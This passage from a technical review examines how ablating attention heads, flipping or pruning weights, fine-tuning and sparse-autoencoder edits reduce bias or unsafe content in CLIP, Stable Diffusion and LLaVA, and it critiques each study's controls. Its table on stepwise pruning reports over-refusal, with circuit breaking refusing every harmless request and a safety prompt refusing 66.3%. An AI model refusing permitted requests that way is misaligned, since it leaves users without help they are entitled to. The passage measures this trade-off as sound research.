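The ranking for age picked a head that mostly carries gender. Head 4 in layer 23, one of the three "age" heads, also dominates the gender result. Ablating the age set lowered V for gender by 0.015, nearly as much as ablating the gender set (0.019), and the team attributes most of the 0.015 drop to this head.

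The gap condition also suits age poorly because ages are ordered and neighbouring groups resemble each other. A head that responds to grey hair would probably be similar to both the "older" prototype, which includes "Senior", and the "middle" one, which includes "Mature adult". The gap between the two would be small, so the head would fail the test even though it carries age. Ablating each of the 64 heads in the last four layers individually and measuring V for age would avoid the ranking. If no head made a difference, that would give some support to the view that age is spread across many heads, though the test would miss two heads that can each compensate for the loss of the other.

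### Objections to the gender result

The team used V to choose the thresholds on the same photos it used to report V, so the result is partly circular. Yasser and colleagues defend this by arguing that the search sets two numbers rather than picking heads one by one, that random heads from the same layers don't produce the effect, and that the TextSpan labels and the corrected doctors support the result even though they didn't guide the search. The first defence is only partly right, because the thresholds determine which heads are included. The second compares the best of up to 2,400 attempts with the average of ten. Running the same search on each random ranking would be a fairer control. Even so, I would expect selection to inflate an effect of this size, not create it.

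The study covers only the last four layers. Yasser and colleagues explain that in earlier layers each head's contribution is already close to its average, so mean ablation removes almost nothing. That is true of a head's direct contribution, but an early head could still detect gender and pass that information to head 4 in layer 23. The study therefore shows where the gender signal reaches the output, but not where the encoder computes it.

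The effect is small, about 5% of the global V. Yasser and colleagues respond that they aimed to show that locating such heads is feasible, not to repair the model, and that the changes are much larger in the most stereotyped classes. The size of the effect may also depend on the test photos. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) argues that spurious features of such photos distort measurements of gender bias. Yasser and colleagues used the same photos before and after, so a change of photos can't explain their result, but the same four heads might have a larger or smaller effect on other photos.

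These results all come from one trained model, and head 4 in layer 23 may do something else in another checkpoint. *Data Matters Most* reports that a larger encoder reduces gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP but increases it in OpenCLIP. Growing OpenCLIP's training data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased its bias further.

### Choosing heads on some occupations and testing on others

A study with a cleaner split avoids part of the circularity. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, used GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures that shows both men and women in each of 177 occupations. They chose heads on 25 occupations and tested on the other 152. (The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Locate then Correct*.)

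Their score, again an attribution, compares mistakes with correct answers. For each picture from the group on which the model performs poorly, they find the head that contributes most to the choice between the right label and its rival. Heads that rank first more often in mistakes count as carriers of the gender cue, and those that rank first more often in correct answers count as carriers of the occupation.

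The edit replaces the output of the first kind of head with its average (zero worked equally well). It strengthens the second kind by doubling the part of each head's output that lies along certain directions. GPT-4o lists features that distinguish the classes, and the text encoder turns those features into the directions.

The table gives the accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, for the ten occupations where each intact model had the widest gaps. "Labelled heads off" means ablating heads that people picked by reading TextSpan labels. Ortho-Cali adjusts the text vectors and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

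| Model | Intact | Labelled heads off | Ortho-Cali | Yeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.0 | 42.2 | 36.2 | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.7 | 42.7 | 29.7 | 18.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 67.7 | 57.8 | 32.5 | 27.4 |

These reductions are far larger than any in the FACET study, but ablation accounts for only part of them. When Yeo and colleagues tested the two parts of the edit separately, switching heads off helped, but strengthening the others helped much more. Applying both parts to random heads worked poorly. Across all the test occupations, the edit reduced the gap in ViT-L/14 from 12.9 to 9.8 points, while Ortho-Cali reduced it to 9.2 without changing any heads. The main gender results report gaps but not accuracy, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose for women or fell for men.

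The team ablated the heads it had found with occupations, then searched FairFace, a collection of face photos, for people who are "evil", "smart", "criminal" and so on. The score measures how over-represented one gender is among the top 1,000 results, and 0 means an even split. Ablation lowered the score from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16, from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14, and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H/14. The heads therefore affect gender bias in searches beyond the occupations used to find them, though not by much in the two larger models.

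On Waterbirds, the team found separate heads for recognising the background and for linking it to a kind of bird. For gender, the same heads did both the recognising and the linking to occupation. Removing heads from these models therefore could not break the link between gender and occupation without also damaging the representation of gender.

### Replacing a head's output with a prototype

In *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions*, Gómez-Grabowska, Gonzàlez and Gomez Bigorda (2026) propose intervening on attention heads to reduce bias. They run pictures with demographic labels through CLIP and identify "expert" heads whose activations reflect those labels. Each time the model runs, they either set these heads' outputs at the CLS token to zero or replace them with a demographic prototype, which here means a typical activation, not a text vector.

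In the example with +2 for men and −2 for women, zeroing gives everyone 0, a male prototype would give everyone +2, and a female prototype would give everyone −2. All three choices stop the head from separating the two groups, but they differ in how far they push all pictures towards "doctor" or "nurse". The displacement Yasser and colleagues saw among nurses could therefore happen here too, and its direction would depend on the prototype.

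The abstract of *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* claims that the method reduces bias as much as the best existing methods or more, without retraining, but gives no figures. The version in the conference programme adds that the method reduces both gender and ethnicity bias without harming performance. Neither version mentions a control with random heads, so the claims are so far weaker evidence than the FACET results that particular heads are responsible.

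The two benchmarks behind the claims measure search results. SISPI contains 49,664 generated pictures of 194 professions, with 32 for each combination of profession, gender and one of four ethnic groups. Its makers used the same random seeds for every group to minimize differences in clothing and setting. This brings the pictures closer to matched pairs, which real photos can't supply. But Stable Diffusion XL generated the pictures, and its text encoders are CLIP-type models, so the pictures may already contain stereotypes, such as female doctors dressed as nurses. The makers acknowledge that the generator may have introduced biases they didn't notice.

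The other benchmark, So-B-IT, comes from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). It takes the top 100 pictures for a word and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. With two groups, a 50/50 split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores 0.47. In an audit of four CLIP models, gender bias was by far the strongest for occupations, while racial bias was strongest for words about religion, politics and education. DebiasCLIP, which had been trained to reduce gender bias, had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias.

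## Pruning weights and neurons that respond to sexual and violent content

To reduce CLIP's bias toward sexual and violent material, D'Incà and colleagues change individual weights, whereas the edits described so far switch off whole attention heads. Their method, Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM), requires no training. It looks for weights that carry more signal when the encoder processes harmful content than when it processes harmless content, and reverses their signs.

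### How UWM scores a weight

UWM treats the text encoder and the image encoder separately. D'Incà and colleagues took 400 tuples for each of ViSU's 20 categories, ran the safe and unsafe items through the encoders, and recorded the inputs to each layer.

Take a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. The weight $\theta_{ij}$ connects input $i$ to output $j$, and $\lVert z_i \rVert$ is the size of input $i$ for one caption or picture. The weight's saliency is the average flow into its output multiplied by the average flow out of its input:

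$$\phi_{ij} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \lVert z_p \rVert\, |\theta_{pj}|\right)\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} \lVert z_i \rVert\, |\theta_{iq}|\right)$$

The team divides this by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of input $i$, because it considers steady signals more reliable. It then averages the result over the safe examples to get a safe score and over the unsafe examples to get an unsafe score. The final score is the unsafe score divided by the safe one.

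Much of the formula cancels in this ratio, because both kinds of content pass through the same weights. If the input sizes were the same for all safe examples, and likewise for all unsafe ones, the ratio would be

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{F_j^{unsafe}}{F_j^{safe}} \cdot \frac{\lVert z_i^{unsafe} \rVert}{\lVert z_i^{safe} \rVert} \cdot \frac{\sigma_i^{safe}}{\sigma_i^{unsafe}}$$

where $F_j$ is the flow into output $j$. The weight's own size matters only as one term in $F_j$, so the score mostly describes the two units that the weight connects. In the text encoder, the team also multiplies the ratio by $|\theta_{ij}|$, which favours large weights.

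Here is an invented layer with two inputs and one output, and therefore two weights. All standard deviations are 1.

| | Weight 1 (0.5) | Weight 2 (−0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Input size, safe content | 4 | 2 |
| Input size, unsafe content | 4 | 6 |
| Safe score | 2.80 | 1.12 |
| Unsafe score | 4.40 | 5.28 |
| Ratio | 1.57 | 4.71 |

For safe content, the average flow into the output is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4)/2 = 1.4. The flow out of the second input is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so weight 2 gets a safe score of 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12. The first input is the same size for both kinds of content, but weight 1 still gets a ratio above 1 because it shares an output with weight 2.

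### Selecting weights and reversing their signs

In each edited layer, UWM selects weights from the top of the ranking until together they hold 2% of the layer's total score. Since these weights have above-average scores, they make up at most about 2% of the layer's weights. In the example, weight 2 holds 75% of the total, so UWM selects only that weight. The paper's formula would require a single weight to hold 98% of the total, which no weight in a large layer could do, so the team presumably used the rule it describes in words.

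UWM then multiplies the selected weights by −1. If the input sizes in the table are also the input values, the layer's output changes like this:

| Weight 2 | Output, safe content | Output, unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (−0.4) | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Deleted (0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sign reversed (+0.4) | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Deleting weight 2 stops the output from separating safe and unsafe content. Reversing its sign instead keeps the separation as clear as before but flips its direction. The reversal also changes the output for safe content by 1.6, because that output depends on this weight too.

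The score is correlational. D'Incà and colleagues do no causal tracing, and they don't test individual weights before choosing them. The only causal evidence is the model's behaviour after the whole edit, and they report no control that reverses the signs of the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers. The ratio can also reflect any other difference between the two halves of ViSU, such as whether the pictures are real photos or generated.

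### Results on CLIP

The team applied UWM to CLIP's ViT-L/14 and compared it with two alternatives. Gradient pruning uses a loss that rewards matching safe items with unsafe ones, then deletes the weights that loss is most sensitive to. Safe-CLIP is the version of CLIP that Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned on ViSU. The first four rows show how often the encoder chooses the safe one of two options.

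| | CLIP | Gradient pruning | UWM | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption, choosing a picture | 73.1% | 73.5% | 71.2% | 50.1% |
| Unsafe caption, choosing a picture | 5.2% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 19.0% |
| Safe picture, choosing a caption | 87.4% | 86.1% | 91.4% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe picture, choosing a caption | 7.6% | 11.0% | 20.5% | 34.1% |
| Group score | 1.2% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Mean zero-shot accuracy, 17 datasets | 72.7% | 56.3% | 61.3% | 54.2% |

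UWM has a larger effect on unsafe inputs than gradient pruning and preserves more accuracy, but it still lowers accuracy by 11.4 points. The loss is larger when the encoder has to distinguish similar categories. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad categories such as ships and frogs, fell from 95.2% to 91.1%. Accuracy on flower species fell from 79.3% to 52.3%, on car models from 76.6% to 54.4%, and on aircraft models from 32.6% to 11.3%.

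General damage can't fully explain these results, because it would push all four preference scores towards 50%. When the model selects a caption for a picture, both scores rise, and the score for safe pictures moves further from 50%. Perhaps the edit makes unsafe captions match every picture less well. But when the model selects a picture for a caption, both scores move towards 50%, as we would expect from general damage.

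The score for harmless captions, which comes closest to measuring an unsafe association, got slightly worse. UWM mainly weakens the encoder's response to unsafe captions.

### What each part of the method contributes

D'Incà and colleagues also edited each encoder alone. Editing only the text encoder raised the group score from 1.2% to 4.0%, close to the 4.5% from editing both. Editing only the image encoder lowered it to 1.0%. Nearly all of the measured effect therefore comes from editing the text encoder.

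They also tried other ways of combining the safe and unsafe scores, with and without the rule that selects weights by their share of the layer's total. The third column shows how often the encoder matches a safe picture to its own caption among all the safe captions. The fourth shows how often it matches both the safe caption and the safe picture in a tuple to the safe option.

| Score | Selection by share | Finds own caption | Safe on harmless inputs | Group score |
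|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | | 39.8% | 67.5% | 1.2% |
| Unsafe score only | No | 24.3% | 60.9% | 4.6% |
| Unsafe score only | Yes | 30.6% | 64.3% | 3.4% |
| Unsafe minus safe | No | 31.0% | 66.2% | 2.6% |
| Unsafe minus safe | Yes | 38.7% | 66.9% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe divided by safe | No | 16.2% | 61.0% | 13.0% |
| Unsafe divided by safe | Yes | 32.0% | 67.8% | 4.5% |

The ratio without the selection rule is the only version whose group score exceeds the 8.3% expected from random numbers, so it shifts the encoder's preferences in a way that random damage would not. But it also ruins retrieval. The number of edited weights probably differs between rows, so the table can't separate the effect of which weights were edited from the effect of how many were.

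Multiplying the text encoder's scores by the size of each weight has a large effect. Without this step, the encoder finds the right caption 38.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the final method, and is safe on harmless inputs in 70.1% of tuples, compared with 67.8%, but its group score is only 1.9%. The team chose the version with the higher group score, but an engineer who mainly wants harmless searches to stay harmless would do better with the milder edit that skips this step.

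Editing either MLP matrix in the text encoder reduced the share of pictures matched to their correct caption to about 3% or less, and editing the first MLP matrix in the image encoder reduced it to zero. The final method edits the second MLP matrix in the image encoder and the output projection matrix in the text encoder's attention blocks, the same type of matrix that DiffQuickFix rewrites. The team chose these matrices because the model still works after they are edited, which doesn't show that they hold the unsafe associations.

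The strength of the edit is adjustable. Selecting more weights raised the safety scores and lowered retrieval performance. Moving the multiplier from −1 towards 1, which leaves the weights unchanged, gradually undid both effects.

### Other encoders and a chat model

D'Incà and colleagues repeated the experiment on two smaller CLIP models, Safe-CLIP, and two image-text encoders trained with objectives other than CLIP's, CoCa and SigLIP.

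| Encoder | Unsafe caption, safe picture chosen | Unsafe picture, safe caption chosen | Safe on harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 4.0% → 8.2% | 8.3% → 16.4% | 63.5% → 62.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 4.6% → 5.8% | 9.2% → 13.5% | 62.2% → 59.7% |
| CoCa | 4.5% → 5.6% | 8.7% → 15.5% | 76.6% → 74.8% |
| SigLIP | 3.5% → 6.7% | 7.9% → 11.1% | 70.7% → 68.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 19.0% → 18.5% | 34.2% → 42.2% | 45.9% → 47.4% |

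The gains on unsafe inputs are smaller than in ViT-L/14. The two smaller CLIP models, CoCa, and SigLIP also became slightly less safe on harmless inputs, so the claim that UWM avoids this side effect of fine-tuning is only partly true. The comparison includes no zero-shot accuracy for these encoders.

LLaVA is a chat model that uses a CLIP image encoder. The team edited that encoder and had LLaVA describe ViSU's unsafe pictures. A language model judged 31.7% of the captions to be unsafe before the edit and 21.9% after it. One measure of caption quality fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. Replacing the image encoder with Safe-CLIP left only 8.0% of captions unsafe, with no measured loss of quality, and adding UWM to Safe-CLIP lowered the share to 3.5%. Safe-CLIP has an advantage in this test because it was fine-tuned on the training part of ViSU.

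Editing the image encoder changed LLaVA's captions, which is odd because the same kind of edit hardly affected CLIP's preferences. The difference may arise because chat models usually use the patch vectors, not just the CLS vector.

### Fine-tuning as the alternative

According to Yousaf and colleagues, Safe-CLIP's training uses one loss to move the vector of an unsafe picture towards its safe caption and away from the other safe captions in the batch, and a matching loss to do the same for unsafe captions and safe pictures. A second pair moves unsafe pictures towards their safe pictures and unsafe captions towards their safe captions. Further losses keep the vectors of safe items near their original positions.

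Safe-CLIP is safer than UWM on unsafe inputs, but given a safe caption, it chooses the safe picture only 50.1% of the time, which is about chance. D'Incà and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model forget useful knowledge. The training objective is another possible explanation. If training gave the picture of a man pointing a gun at a cashier the same embedding as the picture of a man paying, a caption about paying would match both equally well. Training didn't go that far, since the model still chooses the unsafe picture for 81% of unsafe captions, but it may have made the embeddings too similar for the model to match safe captions reliably.

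How much this matters depends on the product. A search engine might return the gun picture for a harmless query. A chat model that treats the gun picture like the picture of paying writes an incorrect caption, but a harmless one, as the developers wanted.

Yousaf and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with a successor, SafeR-CLIP. They argue that Safe-CLIP's first loss does unnecessary damage, because other safe captions in the batch may also fit the unsafe picture, and the training pushes the picture away from them. Their replacement compares only two captions. For an unsafe picture $v_u$, its unsafe caption $t_u$ and a safe caption $t_s$, it is

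$$\log\left(1 + e^{\cos(v_u, t_u) - \cos(v_u, t_s)}\right)$$

If the picture's similarity is 0.29 with the unsafe caption and 0.24 with the safe one, the loss is 0.72. If training swaps the two values, the loss drops to 0.67. The caption vectors come from a frozen copy of the original CLIP, so training can lower this loss only by changing the picture's vector.

They also choose a better target for each unsafe caption by searching the dataset for the closest safe one, rather than using ViSU's own pairs. For example, ViSU pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake, while the search pairs it with "A kid sitting at a table with some food". Training starts with the most similar pairs and adds the harder ones later.

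The table shows their results. "Safe data only" is a CLIP model that they fine-tuned with just the losses that preserve safe items.

| | CLIP | Safe data only | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption finds its safe picture (ViSU) | 2.8% | 2.0% | 14.5% | 27.9% |
| Unsafe picture finds its safe caption (ViSU) | 5.5% | 6.6% | 23.8% | 24.6% |
| Unsafe caption finds its safe picture (NSFWCaps) | 3.8% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
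| Mean zero-shot accuracy, 11 datasets | 74.3% | 67.3% | 52.2% | 60.2% |

SafeR-CLIP recovers 8 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP lost. Fine-tuning on safe data alone accounts for about 7 of the other 14, so half of the remaining loss may have little to do with safety. SafeR-CLIP also improves on Safe-CLIP with real pictures. In a test that mixed pictures from a nudity dataset with ordinary web pictures, unsafe captions retrieved a nude picture 99.6% of the time with CLIP, 43.1% with Safe-CLIP and 27.0% with SafeR-CLIP.

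On NSFWCaps, an unsafe caption now retrieves the safe picture almost as often as the safe caption does (79.5% versus 81.8%). The encoder has therefore lost much of its ability to distinguish the two captions, which would make it a poor content filter. It is unclear whether SafeR-CLIP fixes Safe-CLIP's problem with harmless captions, because Yousaf and colleagues test harmless captions only on collections of harmless pictures.

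They say that UWM offers limited improvements in safety, but leave it out of their comparison. For a rough comparison, D'Incà and colleagues' results, averaged over the same 11 datasets, give an accuracy of 73.8% for CLIP and 61.7% for UWM, a loss of 12 points compared with 14 for SafeR-CLIP. On ViSU, UWM raised the share of unsafe captions matched to their safe picture only from 2.1% to 3.5%. Fine-tuning therefore redirects far more unsafe queries for a similar loss of accuracy. Training on ViSU gave SafeR-CLIP an advantage, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. UWM still has the advantages that it needs no training and leaves the results for harmless captions almost unchanged.

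### ConceptPrune: weights in the image generator

In a text-to-image system, engineers can also remove a concept from the network that generates the image. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) deleted weights from the UNet of Stable Diffusion v1.5, only in the second matrices of its 16 MLP blocks. They call these weights "skilled neurons", though each is a single entry in a weight matrix.

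To find the weights for nudity, they wrote pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a naked man" and "a photo of a man". For each weight $W_{ij}$, they computed the Wanda score, $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert$, where $\lVert h_j \rVert$ is the size of the input from neuron $j$ across the prompts. A weight has to meet two conditions:

1. Its score for the "naked" prompts is in the top 1% of its row, which holds all the weights that feed one output.
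2. Its score for those prompts is higher than its score for the neutral ones.

The weight is the same for both sets of prompts, so the second condition holds whenever neuron $j$ is even slightly more active for the "naked" prompts. The team repeated this for each of the first nine of 50 denoising steps and set to zero every weight that qualified at any of those steps. For the concepts studied, this removed between 1% and 3% of the weights in these matrices, or about 0.12% of the model.

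As with UWM, the score is correlational, and the causal evidence comes from deleting all the selected weights at once. For comparison, the team also deleted high-scoring weights that were more active for the neutral prompts. In their example pictures, deleting the Van Gogh weights removed the style and kept the object, while deleting the other weights did the reverse.

The main test for nudity used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found nudity in the pictures for 796 prompts before the edit and 47 after it, a drop of 94.1%. To measure side effects, the team generated pictures for ordinary COCO captions after removing an artist's style. The pictures' average similarity to the captions, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 31.3 to 29.9. FID, which measures the statistical difference between sets of generated and reference pictures, rose from 14.5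 to 16.9. Both scores got slightly worse, but they don't measure the side effects of the nudity edit.

In tests with ten kinds of object, deleting one had little effect on the others. On average, a classifier recognised the deleted object in 1.7% of the pictures meant to show it, and the other nine in 85.9% of theirs. But the ten objects, which include a church, a golf ball and a fish, are very different from one another. When Chavhan and colleagues deleted one breed of dog, the English springer, they noticed that a few related breeds disappeared too.

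They also applied the method to other parts of the system, including CLIP's text encoder:

| Weights deleted from | Reduction in pictures with nudity |
|---|---|
| UNet, second MLP matrices | 94.1% |
| UNet, first MLP matrices | 67.8% |
| UNet, value matrices in cross-attention | 46.2% |
| Text encoder, second MLP matrices | 9.1% |

Pruning the text encoder also did more damage to other concepts. After the team pruned it to remove the English springer, the classifier recognised the remaining objects in 42.3% of pictures, compared with 93.7% after pruning the UNet. The next method nonetheless removes the concept of nudity from the text encoder.

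### One neuron in an added network

He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 by changing the text encoder's output along one direction. Their method, Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure, adds a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few directions chosen from a large set. Theirs has 3,072 neurons, each with its own direction, and uses only the 32 most active for each vector. They trained it on vectors from the ninth layer of CLIP's text encoder. The "single neuron" is in the autoencoder, not in CLIP, and represents a pattern across many of CLIP's own units.

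To find the right neuron, the team had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without. They kept only neurons that were active for prompts with the concept and never for those without it. From these, they chose the neuron with the highest score on another correlational measure, the number of words or word pieces that activated it multiplied by its average activation.

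The edit subtracts the neuron's direction from the text vectors before the UNet receives them. According to the paper's formula, the amount subtracted depends on how strongly words such as "naked" activate the neuron, not on the user's prompt, so the edit would subtract the same vector even from a prompt about a bowl of fruit. Ordinary ablation would leave that prompt unchanged because the neuron isn't active there.

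On I2P, a detector found 304 exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals in the original model's pictures and 7 after the edit. The paper's headline figures, 646 and 25, also count feet, bellies and armpits. Using the top 20 neurons instead of one reduced the headline count only from 25 to 17. These results may slightly overstate the edit's effect, because some of the prompts used to train the autoencoder came from I2P. They also can't be compared directly with ConceptPrune's, which count prompts rather than body parts.

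The side effects on 3,000 ordinary pictures were small. The pictures' similarity to their captions fell from 31.3 to 31.0. The FID between the edited and the original model's pictures was 15.9, slightly better than for the other methods tested. Identical pictures would score 0, so the edit does change harmless pictures somewhat. He and colleagues compare their results with other removal methods, but not with subtracting a random direction of the same length.

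Violence was harder to remove. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged fell from 40.1% to 17.7%, while two of the older methods lowered it to 16.7% and 14.2%. The way the team searched for the neuron may partly explain this. They described violence with the words "violence, blood, bleeding", and all the example prompts they print mention blood or bleeding. A neuron found this way probably represents blood, which a picture of a beating or a threat may not contain.

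Chavhan and colleagues achieved almost nothing by deleting weights in the text encoder, but He and colleagues removed most nudity by subtracting one direction there. Both results make sense if the encoder represents nudity as a direction spread over many units, because no small set of MLP weights would then carry it alone. If so, a failed edit may mean only that that kind of edit doesn't work in that location.

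### Pruning a chat model in small steps

UWM and ConceptPrune each make all their deletions or sign changes at once. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) remove weights in small steps and test the model as they go. They use "unsafe ticket" to mean a sparse subnetwork that produces harmful answers.

They start with the model's own answers, which a classifier sorts into safe and unsafe. Their score is again a ratio of weight-times-activation scores for unsafe and safe examples, but it counts activations only while the model generates its answer. It can therefore rank weights in the language model but not in the image encoder, which has already run by then. In each round, they delete 10% of the weights in one component, such as a single matrix, and recalculate the scores. They try several deletions in parallel and keep the versions that still predict safe answers well but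 predict unsafe ones less well than before. They stop pruning once 3% of the weights are gone. Unlike the other methods, this one uses the measured effect of each deletion to decide what to delete next.

In the text-only model Mistral-7B, the stepwise search worked much better than deleting weights in one pass. Deleting 3% of the weights in one pass cut unsafe answers from 22.8% to 11.2% and usefulness from 8.07 to 2.70. The stepwise search cut unsafe answers to 1.2% and lowered usefulness only to 7.13.

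Si and colleagues then applied the method to a version of LLaVA built on Mistral-7B and tested the model's safety with harmful requests that combine text and pictures. "Circuit breaking" fine-tunes the model to produce meaningless output for harmful requests, and the safety prompt is an added instruction.

| LLaVA | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% | 17.0% | 7.88 |
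| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 7.06 |
| Safety prompt | 2.5% | 66.3% | 6.36 |
| Stepwise pruning | 2.0% | 26.3% | 6.45 |

Pruning gives the best balance between avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding unnecessary refusals. According to the abstract, the loss of utility is minimal, but utility fell by 18%. This left it at about the same level as with the safety prompt, which an operator can remove at any time.

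## What else the model loses and whether the removal lasts

Nearly every removal described so far damaged something besides its target. An edit that took out one unsafe association and left everything else alone would be a clean removal, and the case for expecting one rests on three premises:

1. A small set of components carries the association.
2. That set does nothing else of value.
3. The rest of the model works as before without it.

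### Whether a small set carries the association

A small set of heads can carry a large part of an association, but none of these searches found a set that carries all of one. The search for heads that read text came closest: in ViT-L, switching off 29 of 384 heads recovered 73% of the accuracy lost to printed labels. For gender, removing four heads had a clear effect, but the model still labelled more than half of the female doctors as nurses. Removing the heads picked for age had almost no effect.

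Percentages can also make a set of heads look smaller than it is. Yasser and colleagues describe their four heads as 1% of all attention heads, but the four make up 6% of the 64 heads in the last four layers, the only layers they searched. Those 64 heads supply most of the picture information that reaches the output directly.

### Superposition

At most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another in a space of 768-number vectors, and CLIP recognises far more things than that. A network can represent the extra features by giving them directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the overlapping features appear in the same picture.

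Deleting a direction can also affect unrelated concepts that overlap with it. Suppose an encoder has only two dimensions and stores guns at (1, 0), lighthouses at (0.8, 0.6) and umbrellas at (0, 1). It gives each picture the label whose direction has the highest dot product with the picture's vector. To remove guns, an engineer sets the first coordinate to zero.

| Picture | Vector before | Label before | Vector after | Label after |
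|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | (1, 0) | Gun (1.0) | (0, 0) | None (all scores 0) |
| Lighthouse | (0.8, 0.6) | Lighthouse (1.0) | (0, 0.6) | Umbrella (0.6) |
| Umbrella | (0, 1) | Umbrella (1.0) | (0, 1) | Umbrella (1.0) |

The lighthouse's score on its own direction falls from 1 to 0.36, below its umbrella score of 0.6, so the encoder now classifies it as an umbrella. A different linear edit wouldn't help, because any matrix that sends the gun's vector to zero makes the lighthouse and umbrella vectors point the same way.

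If each number is the output of one neuron, the first neuron responds to both guns and lighthouses. Real examples are similar, such as the CLIP neuron that Gandelsman and colleagues linked to both "yacht" and "cirrus". D'Incà and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their method, since a single weight may hold overlapping knowledge.

How much damage a deletion does depends on the overlap. If $d$ is the deleted direction and $f$ another feature's direction, both of length 1, the feature keeps

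$$1 - (f \cdot d)^2$$

of its score on itself. With the overlap of 0.8 above, that is 0.36. With an overlap of 0.1, it is 0.99, so deleting one well-chosen direction in a large space may cost each of the other features very little. Neurons and heads are cruder targets because each can serve several features at once.

Head 4 in layer 23, one of the gender heads, may be an example. It also appeared in the set for age, and switching it off raised Cramér's V for age among guards from 0.238 to 0.252. But this is weak evidence, because the share of older guards the model recognised fell only from 44.8% to 41.4%, a difference of one person out of 29.

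### Heads with one meaning and two uses

A component can be hard to remove cleanly even if it has only one meaning. Madasu and colleagues devised a measure of how consistent a head's meaning is, the Concept Consistency Score. They computed it for the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models, in three steps:

1. Take the top five descriptions that TextSpan gives the head.
2. Have ChatGPT name the one concept that best covers them.
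3. Ask three other language models whether each description fits that concept, and count only the descriptions on which all three say yes.

The score runs from 0 to 5. One head with a score of 5 has the concept "People", and its descriptions include "Playful siblings", "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". Another head, which ChatGPT named "Professions", scored at most 1 because its descriptions include "A leg" and "Urban street fashion". One of the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand and mostly agreed with the language models. The score is correlational because it comes from TextSpan's labels, not from an intervention.

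The causal evidence comes from switching heads off by setting their attention weights to zero. These are the results for two of OpenAI's models on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and Country-211, where the model guesses which country a photo was taken in.

| Model and test | Intact | Heads scoring 5 off | Heads scoring 0 or 1 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 51.7% | 65.4% |
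| ViT-B/16, Country-211 | 22.8% | 10.7% | 21.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| ViT-L/14, Country-211 | 31.9% | 23.2% | 30.6% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because more heads score 5 than score 0 or 1. Going by the paper's percentages, the third column has 10 consistent heads switched off in ViT-B/16 and 16 in ViT-L/14, while the fourth has only 4 and 11 inconsistent ones. Switching off the same number of random heads is a better control, and over five draws this also did less damage than switching off the consistent heads. But the paper doesn't report whether the random heads came from the same layers, and heads in early layers contribute little directly. There are also exceptions, such as the ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION data, where switching off the inconsistent heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%, while switching off the consistent ones lowered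 it only to 78.9%.

The consistent heads also seem to handle the concepts they are labeled with. Switching off only the location heads in ViT-B/16 cut accuracy on Country-211 from 22.8% to 14.1%, while switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. This suggests that a concept can be traced to particular heads, but that removing them also harms legitimate tasks that rely on the concept.

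Madasu and colleagues then searched FairFace's face photos for 104 occupations and measured how over-represented the most favoured group was among the top 900 results. Turning off the consistent heads reduced this skew for gender in all six models, though by less than 4 points in each. For race, the skew fell in five models, most in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 (64.6 to 55.6), and rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (59.3 to 59.8). On a second set of pictures, gender skew in ViT-B/16 rose from 0.8 to 2.0. The paper's text nevertheless describes the FairFace reductions as consistent across all models, and calls it a paradox that the heads CLIP needs most for its ordinary work are also the main source of its social bias.

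That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the bias tests have no control with random or inconsistent heads. An encoder that has lost some of its ability to match words to pictures selects faces more randomly, which reduces skew. The model whose race skew fell most also lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100. General damage may not explain everything, since race skew in the LAION version of ViT-L/14 fell by 6.3 points while CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by only 3.3. A run with random heads from the same layers would show how much of the change comes from the choice of heads.

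Even so, the "People" head shows how the paradox could arise. An encoder needs to represent whether a photo shows a man or a woman to match the caption "A photo of a woman", and it can use the same signal to choose between "doctor" and "nurse". Yeo and colleagues found something similar, in that the same heads recognised gender and linked it to occupations. The head represents a single concept that has both a good use and a bad one, so superposition is not involved.

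### Whether sparse autoencoders separate the meanings

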